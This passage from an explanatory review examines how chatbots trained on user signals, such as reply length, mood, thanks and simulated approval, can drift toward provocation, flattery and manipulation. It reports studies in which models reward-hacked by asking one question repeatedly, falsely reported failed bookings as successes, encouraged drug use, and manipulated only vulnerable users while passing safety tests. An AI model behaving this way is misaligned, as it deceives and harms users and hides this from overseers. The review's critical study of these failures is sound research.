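Comparing the two signals directly gives a much clearer result. Controversial replies were 16 points more common under "replied" than under joy, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the fact that it is the largest in the column. Unfriendly replies were 6.5 points more common, with a margin of 5.6, which is less convincing because there are many pairs of signals to compare. Since the same BlenderBot model generated the candidate replies each time, this is good evidence that the choice of signal can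 change how controversial a chatbot is.

Up to 10 percent of the labels are wrong, which is a lot when only 9 percent of replies are unfriendly to begin with. If GPT-3.5 made the same mistakes for every version, the errors would mostly have made real differences between versions look smaller. The instructions also did not define "controversial", so the label could cover both an insult to a whole nation and a reasonable opinion about taxes.

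### Does the bot provoke people into answering?

Pang and colleagues guess that the "replied" version produced controversial and unfriendly messages because both provoke users into answering again. Their experiment couldn't test this, because the crowdworkers only read the new replies and nobody continued the conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea. In its randomized experiment, anger at a chatbot's manipulative reply to a goodbye helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, though not why they stayed longer.

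The guess fits only part of the table. If provoking people made them write long, angry messages, selecting for messages of at least 20 words should also have raised the rate of controversial responses, but that rate was exactly the same as ordinary BlenderBot's. According to the abstract, optimizing for conversation length can make a bot more controversial, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from the signal that counts any answer, however short.

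The kinds of people who used the bot may explain this difference. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the same public deployment of BlenderBot, where about 30 percent of users were hostile or were testing its limits. Conversations with many messages flagged by a safety filter were longer, averaging 25.15 messages against 22.13 for the rest, but the users' messages in them were shorter, averaging 9.32 words against 10.67. A classifier could therefore learn to associate controversy with getting a reply but not with getting a long one, even if the bot's remarks didn't cause people to stay.

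This effect would have to be subtle, though. According to the published counts, users answered about nine in ten bot messages in both groups, and the share was at most about one percentage point higher in the hostile conversations. The classifier could learn little from the kind of conversation alone, so provocation remains a plausible explanation.

The classifier favored controversial responses only mildly. If each of 20 candidates independently had a 17 percent chance of being controversial, at least one would be controversial 98 percent of the time. The true figure is lower because candidates for the same conversation share a subject, but a classifier that strongly favored controversy could still have raised the rate of controversial responses well above 24.5 percent.

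A length reward might also favor intimacy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the conversation continued for more than 50 percent longer.

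These are correlations in an unusual group of users, and people already attached to a chatbot may have both prompted such messages and talked longer. But a classifier trained on logs like these to predict conversation length would probably score declarations of love highly, even if they didn't cause anyone to keep talking.

### What a cheerful bot may avoid

Pang and colleagues caution that the drop in controversy under the joy signal could come from avoiding serious subjects that people may want to talk about, such as their indignation about social injustice or their own misfortunes. They did not formally evaluate how the bots handled such conversations.

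Suppose a user writes that their landlord is evicting them. A good reply might ask how long they have to move out, and the user's answer would probably be worried or angry. A joke about moving to a beach would be more likely to get a message that a classifier labels as joy. If the question mentions unfair landlords, GPT-3.5 might mark it as controversial and the joke as harmless. The joy signal would then look good on both measures for a reply that didn't help the user.

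The signal that accepts neutral messages should be less prone to this, since someone can discuss an eviction in a neutral tone. It lowered controversy only to 13.0 percent, a change within the margin, but it also produced the most questions.

### A robot that learned how to speak

Song and colleagues placed Sota, a childlike robot 28 centimeters tall, beside a mall's floor maps for 12 days. It gave directions and chatted with visitors, using OpenAI's GPT-4 models to write what it said. Its six speaking styles combined three speeds (slow, normal and fast) with two levels of detail (concise and detailed). The three rewards were a visitor's rating of at least 6 out of 7, an ending with a goodbye or thanks, and a conversation of at least two turns. A conversation had two turns if the visitor answered the robot's greeting and then spoke again after its reply. Three of the researchers watched through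 the robot's camera and decided by majority vote whether an encounter met the farewell or two-turn standard.

The robot chose styles by Thompson sampling, a method that favors what has worked so far but continues to try alternatives. The method keeps a Beta(α, β) distribution of plausible success rates for each style, adding 1 to α after a success and 1 to β after a failure. A style that starts at Beta(1, 1), where every rate is equally plausible, reaches Beta(4, 3) after three successes and two failures, with a mean of 4/7, or 0.57. Before each encounter, the robot drew a random number from each style's distribution and used the style with the highest draw. A little-used style is sometimes chosen because its distribution is wide, but a style that keeps failing seldom is.

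For each reward, the researchers planned five encounters with every style and then 450 in which the algorithm chose the style. Missing data reduced the total for the two-turn reward from 480 to 467. The researchers also ran 450 encounters in which the robot used the styles about equally often, and they scored each of these on all three rewards. In the table, the "learning" columns give the number of encounters and the success rate, and the "even" columns give the success rate when the robot used the styles about equally.

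| Style | Rating, learning | Farewell, learning | Two turns, learning | Rating, even | Farewell, even | Two turns, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 44 (41%) | 96 (33%) | 198 (60%) | 42% | 27% | 41% |
| Slow, detailed | 39 (49%) | 9 (0%) | 8 (25%) | 40% | 29% | 51% |
| Normal, concise | 98 (63%) | 148 (39%) | 99 (56%) | 63% | 24% | 47% |
| Normal, detailed | 240 (61%) | 105 (36%) | 18 (50%) | 57% | 43% | 64% |
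| Fast, concise | 16 (38%) | 114 (39%) | 27 (44%) | 74% | 50% | 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 43 (56%) | 8 (0%) | 117 (60%) | 72% | 47% | 76% |

Under the rating reward, the robot spoke at normal speed in 70 percent of encounters, usually in detail. Under the farewell reward, it most often spoke at normal speed and concisely, though three other styles were nearly as successful. Under the two-turn reward, it mostly alternated between slow, concise speech and fast, detailed speech. Song and colleagues suggest that slow speech makes a robot seem more approachable and that fast, detailed speech gives people more to respond to, but they didn't test either explanation.

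The paper concludes that the style the robot learns depends on how success is defined. Under the two-turn reward, the robot most often spoke slowly and concisely. When ratings were the reward, that style earned a high rating only 41 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for normal, concise speech. This is what one would expect if keeping people talking required different behavior from pleasing them.

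The encounters that used the styles evenly don't show that pattern. The two fast styles did best on all three rewards, and slow, concise speech was the least likely to reach two turns. Song and colleagues warn against comparing these encounters with the others, because they collected most of these on holidays and most of the others on weekdays. That is a good reason not to judge the algorithm by the comparison, but their main conclusion has the same problem, because each reward was also tested on different visitors. They ran two conditions at a time on different floors and started another when one finished.

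The learning robot also didn't clearly succeed more often. Its overall success rates were 57 percent for ratings, 36 percent for farewells and 57 percent for two turns, compared with 58, 37 and 58 percent when the styles were used evenly. The difference in visitors may have hidden an improvement.

Early bad luck may explain some of the algorithm's choices. Under the farewell reward, fast, detailed speech failed in all five of its initial encounters, so the algorithm tried it only three more times, and it failed in those too. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that long answers prevent a tidy ending, but visitors said goodbye or thanked the robot in 47 percent of encounters with that style when styles were assigned evenly. A style with a true success rate of 36 percent would fail in all five initial encounters about one time in nine.

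Song and colleagues also modeled statistically how the effect of each style varied with the situation. Compared with slow, concise speech, detailed speech at normal speed did better with people who came alone, and concise speech at normal speed made a proper farewell more likely with them. With bystanders nearby, detailed speech at normal speed and fast, concise speech did comparatively badly at reaching two turns. Visitors whose motive the researchers coded as educational gave three of the styles better ratings.

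The paper reports that people alone gave lower ratings than groups, and that their odds of giving a high rating were about a fifth as large. But in this kind of model, that figure applies only to the baseline style, which was slow and concise. For normal, detailed speech, the estimated odds were about 1.5 times as high for people alone as for groups (0.21 × 7.03).

All these results are tentative. Of the 114 effects estimated across the three models, 10 were significant at the 5 percent level, when about 6 would be expected by chance. It was also difficult to judge why someone had approached the robot, and the people coding the videos agreed only moderately. It is sensible for a robot to adapt to the situation, but these particular rules need a larger test before a developer adopts them.

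### Longer training and repeated deployment

Reranking can make a common habit dominant, but it has much less effect on rare behavior. If 10 percent of the candidates are compliments and the classifier always prefers compliments, best-of-20 will send one 88 percent of the time. A manipulative remark that appears once in 1,000 candidates can't exceed 2 percent, however high its score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit on the KL divergence from the original model,

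log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*,

which is about 2.05 for 20 candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model, although it warns that KL divergence alone is a poor measure of how far a method has overoptimized its reward.

Pang and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work. They expected it to need protection against reward hacking because their classifiers were imperfect. Nie and colleagues later had the same concern about Meta's classifiers.

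Repeated rounds of reranking could also change a bot's replies much more than a single round. Suppose a developer trains a bot to imitate its own top-ranked replies, reranks the new bot's replies, and repeats the process. If the classifier always ranks first a remark that starts out as one reply in 10,000, the remark will make up about 0.2 percent of replies after one round, 4 percent after two and 55 percent after three.

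The mall robot learned from people as it went along, but it could change only its speed and level of detail. The researchers had tried all six styles beforehand and judged them safe, so the robot could not learn to use flattery or insults to get the reward. Its encounters were also too short to show how a person's response to a style would change over weeks of regular use.

Pang and colleagues hope that redeploying a bot and collecting new reactions would correct excesses such as asking too many questions. This could work if people stopped answering the questions. But under the "replied" signal, even a complaint like "why do you keep asking me that?" counts as a success, so the next classifier could learn to favor the same questions even more.

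## Training on what users' replies say

Newer systems use a language model to interpret the content of the user's next message, whereas the BlenderBot experiments scored only its length or mood. In the invented chat about a broken printer, the question about the user's favorite color scored well on most signals because the user responded with a 60-word complaint. A model that reads the complaint can label the question a bad reply, and it can label the power-button advice a good one because the user wrote "thanks, that solved it, bye." This method still doesn't help when people take good advice and leave without replying.

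### Finding feedback in public logs

Most of this research uses two public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversations.

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend read 300 conversations and found 101 cases of feedback. They then used a language model to extract more than 170,000 cases from a million conversations. Their scheme has one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the reply left out.

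Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini these categories, some worked examples and a whole conversation, and had it label every user message after the first. They compared its labels with their own for 109 conversations. It correctly told praise, dissatisfaction and no feedback apart 55 percent of the time, up from 30 percent with the 2024 instructions. But only 26 percent of the messages it labeled as praise were praise, down from 70 percent with the old instructions.

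Liu and colleagues report that more than half of users' later messages contain feedback. That figure is probably too high for ordinary chats, because they used LMSYS conversations in which the 2024 researchers had already found feedback. For WildChat, *WildReward* estimates that 17 percent of follow-up messages are negative and 1 percent positive. Jin and colleagues define feedback more broadly, to include refining the original request. Excluding opening requests, their WildChat counts work out to about 36 percent feedback and 1.7 percent praise. After the fifth turn, feedback made up 83 percent of messages, perhaps because people who got what they wanted had already left.

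### Informative about users, noisy for training

Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both logs. In LMSYS they also scored lower on quality, which was based on features such as specificity and complexity (0.18, against 0.31 for random prompts). Many were attempts to get a model to break its rules. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were slightly better than average (0.33 against 0.31). These comparisons are rough, because many of the messages labeled as praise were probably something else. Refusals don't explain much of the dissatisfaction, since they made up less than 3 percent of replies whether users were pleased or not.

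The team then tried several ways of training on the feedback. The simplest was KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticized replies less likely. The others used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers for a smaller model to imitate. One version gave GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint and had it write an answer that addressed it. Another had it answer the same request without the complaint. A control used new answers to random requests, whether or not the user had complained.

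The table gives the results for training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticized replies (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
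| New answers to criticized requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on answers that addressed users' complaints gave the best MT-Bench scores, but it did much worse on WildBench than imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests. With the LMSYS data, the WildBench result was the same for both models, but on MT-Bench, addressing complaints helped Vicuna but not Mistral. Most of Mistral's improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model rather than from users' complaints.

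Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Their training method makes this likely. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model learns to give a vegan recipe to a person who asked only for pasta. A reward model that didn't see the complaint preferred the new answer that addressed it over the one that didn't only 19 percent of the time for LMSYS and 9 percent for WildChat.

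### Five levels of satisfaction

*WildReward* trains a reward model on the feedback in WildChat users' messages. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The researchers dropped the messages that remained neutral after further checks, which left about 186,000 labeled replies.

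Under the instructions, a follow-up question that builds on the reply counts as positive engagement only if it also expresses positive emotion, as in "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" The user's mood therefore still affects the label. A calm "what happens if we scale it?" would normally be labeled neutral.

Some labels depend on more than the user's message. In unclear cases, the researchers let the labeling model judge the chatbot's reply. They also changed 12,310 neutral labels to positive because the user had written a similar, positive message within two turns. This increased the number of positive labels by 29 percent, but they checked only 20 of these cases, 18 of which supported the change.

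With the neutral level gone, the remaining levels become scores *y* from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that *y* exceeds each of the first three scores, and the reward is

*R* = 1 + P(*y* > 1) + P(*y* > 2) + P(*y* > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Training on ordered levels lets the model learn that a correction is better than an outright rejection, without assuming the levels are equally spaced.

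People often complain when a model properly refuses a harmful request, and the refusal is then labeled as a bad reply. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to look for these cases and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3 percent of the data. Without the correction, the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer only 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent with it. But on harmless requests, the correction reduced how often the model scored a helpful answer above a refusal, from 97.0 to 72.0 percent of the time.

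The larger reward model scored 69.7 percent on the hard part of a test that pits correct answers against misleading style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, scored 62.8. On some other tests, it did worse than the conventional models. The researchers also used it to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs. This is good evidence that labels from ordinary conversations can improve a model's answers, although none of these benchmarks measures flattery.

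### Learning from the message itself

A single score discards most of what a detailed complaint contains. Jin and colleagues instead had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its reply in light of the user's complaint, then used DPO to train it to prefer the new version. They also had a language model summarize each user's preferences from past conversations, and gave the chatbot this summary, called a persona, during training.

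Ten people preferred the new model to the original Llama in 72.6 percent of comparisons. The complaints account for only part of the gain. In an automated test where the models didn't see a persona, the original Llama's replies beat ChatGPT's logged ones 32.5 percent of the time. Training on rewrites made without the complaint raised this to 46.3 percent, and training on rewrites that used the complaint raised it to 52.0 percent.

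The results also depended on discarding bad rewrites. Scores for personal fit and quality rose by 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it. The filter used a conventional reward model, so the method still needed the kind of preference data that Jin and colleagues hoped to replace.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without labels, rewrites and a reward model. Their method compares how likely the model was to write each word before and after it sees the user's next message *o*:

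*A* = log(π(word | conversation, *o*)/π(word | conversation)).

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and replies, "I said YES or NO only." If adding this complaint to the model's context lowers the probability of an unwanted word from 0.3 to 0.03, *A* is about −2.3 and training makes the word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, *A* stays close to zero.

Training on about 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for useful feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised it to 50.7 but slightly lowered the model's score on difficult math and coding questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may encourage evasive or misleading replies, and that their method can't distinguish such encouragement from useful feedback. If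 a model gives in when someone insists on a false claim, the method would train it to accept the claim from the start.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) sort the parts of each message into corrections the original task required, optional preferences, and remarks that offer no clear lesson. Corrections change the model's default behavior. A second component learns when an optional preference applies, so a request for a vegan recipe need not affect everyone who asks for pasta. The first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and usable in 50.4 percent of WildChat cases, compared with 97.0 percent in a benchmark with simulated users. Methods that work with simulated users may therefore do much worse with real ones.

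### What users notice and models miss

Don-Yehiya and colleagues based their defense of user feedback on 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, math and logic. They had a language model insert an error into a good answer four times per request. The errors reversed cause and effect, omitted something essential, swapped one name for another or reversed a logical condition. In one omission, a database command that should have deleted only inactive users would delete all users. The same model also wrote feedback explaining how to fix the error.

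Other models then tried to improve the damaged answer, with or without the feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the problem, including in 1,000 cases with feedback from real conversations.

| Model | Inserted errors, no feedback | Inserted errors, with feedback | Real cases, no feedback | Real cases, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

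Feedback helped, but the paper's title, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, is too strong, because Gemini found and fixed most of the inserted errors without feedback. The feedback was also unusually good, because its author knew exactly what was wrong. In a smaller trial, telling Gemini only that there was a problem raised its success rate by 3.4 points, while a full explanation raised it by 9.3 points.

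The results from real conversations are harder to interpret. An automated judge decided whether the new answer did what the user asked, so a model that gave in when a user wrongly rejected a correct answer could count as a success. Human reviewers agreed closely with the judge on the inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but not on the real cases (0.24).

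Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that language models are poor at recognizing these improvements. They selected cases where Gemini fixed an inserted error only when given feedback, then had a stronger model compare the answers Gemini wrote with and without it. The stronger model chose the correct answer only 54.6 percent of the time, and seemed to favor stylistic changes over substantive corrections.

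This could explain why automated comparisons in earlier work often favored answers written without feedback. It doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' WildBench results, which came from models answering new requests after training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they showed that feedback helps fix the reply it concerns, but not that it improves later replies.

### From pleasant moods to thanks

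Training on what users say should remove some of a chatbot's incentive to ingratiate itself. Someone who wants help with a printer and gets a compliment will often complain, and the complaint now counts against the reply. Explicit praise is also rare, and Li and colleagues' rules would ignore a simple "thank you" because it doesn't identify anything the task required.

But training on complaints can reward ingratiation too. If a bot corrects a user's false claim and the user answers "No, you're wrong," *WildReward*'s labels would probably mark the correction as a bad reply. If the bot had agreed and the user had thanked it, the agreement would have received the highest label. The same problem arises with refusals, but *WildReward* only checked refusals of harmful requests, not replies that rightly disagreed with the user.

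Votes provide some evidence of how often people prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies people chose with the ones they rejected in three sets of preference data. In Chatbot Arena, the chosen reply was the more agreeable one 28.4 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8 percent of the time. That gap of 8.6 points grew to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For such claims in a dataset whose annotators came from five countries, the less agreeable reply was chosen more often, by 2.3 points. People who vote on two replies may judge differently from people who answer one, but LMSYS conversations also come from Chatbot Arena, so users in that log may also praise agreeable replies more often.

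Users also sometimes thank a chatbot that has failed them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model on nearly 40,000 of *WildReward*'s labels to judge users' reactions. The model scored "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A second version, trained on labels from a larger model, chose each day's training examples for a shopping assistant that served simulated customers. In three of five runs, it misclassified one to three polite farewells as successes on the first night, and the assistant almost stopped completing purchases.

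Kongsilp's third version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and farewells it misread as success from 15.8 to 1.0 percent. In a customer-service test where the simulated customers couldn't see the outcome, the judge classified their replies correctly, but 80 percent of the examples it selected were failures for which they had thanked the assistant. This is the closest test so far of whether the problem moves from users' mood to their thanks. It shows that rewarding thanks can reward bad work, but Kongsilp measured only whether tasks were completed, not whether the assistant learned to seek thanks.

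None of these studies trained a chatbot on labeled messages and then measured whether it flattered people, endorsed their mistakes or tried to draw thanks. This omission matters more because Jin and colleagues used personas. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. They also wrote 3,298 test messages and recorded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. Researchers could use these messages to compare two copies of a chatbot, one trained with praise labels and one without.

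## Training against simulated users

Chatbots trained on the reactions of simulated users, usually language models told to play a person, have learned to flatter users, mislead them and encourage them to take drugs.

### Bots that practiced on bots

The first simulated users only supplied conversation. In 2016 Li and colleagues had two bots talk to each other and computed the reward from their text. A quarter of the reward was for being easy to answer. The program took eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and calculated

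*r*₁ = −average of [log *p*(dull reply | bot's turn) ÷ words in the dull reply],

so a turn earned more if a dull answer was unlikely to follow it. Another quarter penalized a bot for resembling its own previous turn, and the remaining half rewarded turns that fitted the conversation so far.

Conversations between the trained bots lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the model that training started from. Part of this gain was to be expected, because the reward penalized dull and repetitive turns, and the count stopped at the first one. Judges preferred the trained bots' conversations 72 percent of the time and the starting model's 12 percent, but for single replies they preferred the trained bots only 40 percent of the time and the starting model 36 percent.

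The trained bot often ended its turn with a question, and it sometimes drifted off topic. In one conversation, the two bots repeatedly asked each other's name and age and gave the same answers, "Daniel" and "Twelve." The repetition penalty missed this loop because it compared only consecutive turns by the same bot. Li and colleagues wrote that the system would ideally get its rewards from real people.

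In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) simulated only the sentiment of the user's next message. They trained one model to recognize sentiment and used it to label users' messages in recorded dialogue. They then trained a second model to predict the next message's sentiment from the bot's reply and the message before it. They used this prediction, which was right about 71 percent of the time, as the reward. To keep the language readable, they combined reward training with ordinary imitation.

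Crowdworkers rated replies in 50 dialogues from 1 to 5. HappyBot scored 3.33 for empathy, compared with 3.18 for a bot rewarded for its own positive sentiment and 3.01 for one trained by imitation alone. The paper gives no margins of error. One example shows why the user's sentiment may be the better target. When someone described freezing in fear before a roller coaster ride, the bot rewarded for its own sentiment said it sounded like a lot of fun, while HappyBot guessed that the person had been scared. But the raters saw only one reply per dialogue, so they couldn't have noticed if a bot gave everyone the same sympathy. Shin and colleagues reported no test for flattery or repetition.

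In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained a bot by having it talk to a fixed copy of itself. One part of the bot, the "manager", chose a list of numbers representing the whole reply, and another, the "worker", chose the words. Training adjusted both to raise five rewards: positive sentiment in the bot's replies, questions, low repetition, similarity to the other speaker's message, and low toxicity. The researchers limited each side to three turns after the opening line because longer simulated conversations tended to degenerate.

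When people chatted with the bots, the two-level bot trained on all five rewards got a total rating of 14.49 out of 28, barely above the untrained model's 14.27. Training only at the word level lowered the total to 13.84. The question reward produced the clearest case of reward hacking. The word-level bot trained on it learned to ask one question repeatedly and got the lowest rating in the study (9.80), yet people's chats with it were the longest, at 12.98. With the same reward, the two-level bot was rated 14.14, so the training method can affect whether a bot exploits a weak reward. Saleh and colleagues interpreted the longer chats with their best bot as a sign of interest, but people chatted even longer with the bot that repeated one question.

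### Training on a simulated thumbs-up

These early bots could do little harm beyond boring people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and built four settings in which a user might approve of a harmful reply.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
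|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as return to heroin | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To report a false success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skip a medication | To leave out the dangers, making the user more likely to do it |
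| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model wrote the users' backgrounds and opening messages. In most settings, a second copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For example, if the model gave 8 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4, the reply scored 7.2.

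They then treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. With 160 conversations, that makes ten of each. They used these fractions because the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally. They trained the model on both groups with KTO, the method Liu and colleagues used on real praise and complaints. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

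Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised keeping the inventory straight so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed the same kinds of behavior, so the problem wasn't limited to Llama.

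The settings rewarded harmful replies. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk in the action-advice setting always had a good experience afterward. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that this was somewhat unrealistic, and said they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it would. The model still had to find the harmful replies by chance, because its safety training had made them rare.

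### The vulnerable 2 percent

Williams and colleagues also mixed two kinds of users in the therapy setting, because many people in trouble would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement. "Gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, and the others rewarded it for good advice. A note in the model's memory described each user's character. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior and behave properly with everyone else.

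In two test conversations, a chef wrote the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. When the memory described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When it described him as gullible, the model said his staff and family were weak and his wife should be more submissive.

How training examples are selected helps explain why such a small group can have so much influence. If the 2 percent of conversations with gameable users all got the highest ratings, they would make up about a third of the top sixteenth, so these users' approval would be heavily overrepresented in training.

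The word "gullible" was a strong hint, so Williams and colleagues tried weaker ones, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only difference in the memory was the user's favorite color, and the model learned to encourage harm with users who liked red but not with those who liked blue. In another, both groups started with identical information, so the model had to tell them apart from the conversation, which it did imperfectly. In that version, 75 percent of conversations with gameable users became harmful, compared with 20 percent of those with other users.

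### Safeguards that hid the harm

Adding safety examples did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. It made the model look safer on standard tests, though. Its score on a test of agreement with users' mistaken answers fell from 0.14 before any of this training to 0.06, and its toxicity score fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Without the safety data, training in which 2 percent of users were gameable left both scores about unchanged. General tests rarely include the cues that trigger harmful replies to a small group.

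The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often helped, but none was consistently the best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from reporting false bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a user wondered whether subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, the model agreed and suggested watching a short film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed.

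In the therapy-talk and political-question settings, the filter removed much of the harmful behavior from the training examples, but the trained models still produced it. Williams and colleagues concluded that a model can learn harmful behavior from borderline examples that pass a filter. In the other two settings, the filter often failed to detect the harmful behavior. A developer who used the same kind of program to check the finished model could also miss it.

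### From approval to mood and length

These experiments rewarded the model for simulated approval, which is explicit feedback even though it came from a program. They did not train the model on implicit reactions, such as the mood of users' messages or how long users stayed.

The result probably also holds in most of these settings when the reward is the user's mood rather than a rating, because people who approve of a reply tend to sound pleased in their next message. In one action-advice conversation, a simulated transplant patient skipped a dose of medication after the model made light of the risk, then wrote that it felt amazing. A sentiment classifier would have scored that message highly. Mood is a noisier signal than a rating, so training might take longer, but the noise would not favor honest advice.

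Rewarding conversation length would probably encourage different behavior. Someone who believes a false booking confirmation has little reason to keep talking, so a length reward might discourage that lie. It might instead favor another strategy the model learned, asking for more details as if the tool hadn't failed. Encouraging a gambler could end the conversation quickly or lead to a long one about lottery numbers. The finding about selective treatment applies more generally, because a model rewarded for length could also learn which people stay longer when it flatters or provokes them.

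A reward for long conversations also depends on the effects of many replies. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. They attributed this to their training method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) comes closer to rewarding engagement itself. It uses simulated users to continue each conversation to the end, then trains the chatbot to favor replies that lead to higher engagement. In emotional support, engagement is 1 if the user fully expresses their thoughts and feelings and 0 otherwise. In conversations about giving to charity, it is the user's donation divided by the $2 maximum. A $2 donation gets the same score whether the user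 gave it because of a good argument or because of pressure.

### Rewarding a simulated user's feelings

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, rewarded a change in feelings directly. Their simulated user, developed at Tencent, has a personality, a problem and a hidden aim, such as getting advice or being told they did nothing wrong. After each reply, it reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and answers. The reward for the conversation is

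*r* = final emotion score ÷ 100.

This reward is closer to the MIT group's sentiment reward than a thumbs-up is, but the simulator outputs the score directly, so there is no need to infer a feeling from the user's words.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 500 such users. Its average emotion score on a test with new simulated users rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. Its other abilities changed little. Its math score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0, and its instruction-following score fell from 70.4 to 68.6.

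DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the main result shows that the model learned to please that simulator. The model was not trained on everyday small talk, and its score there, again with simulated users, rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

The trained model also praised and sympathized more, and it still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues welcomed this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy, but it could be worse for a user who needs a practical answer. Versions trained to reply without first writing out their reasoning tended to repeat stock reassurances such as "You're not alone", a phrase on the MIT group's list of supportive expressions.

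Wang and colleagues said their reward resisted hacking because the simulator gives a reason for each change in its score and the simulated users have different goals. They checked whether the model had raised its score by writing longer replies, and found that it hadn't. But checking length can miss flattery, which can be short, and they didn't test whether the model agreed with users who were wrong.

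### A controlled test for flattery

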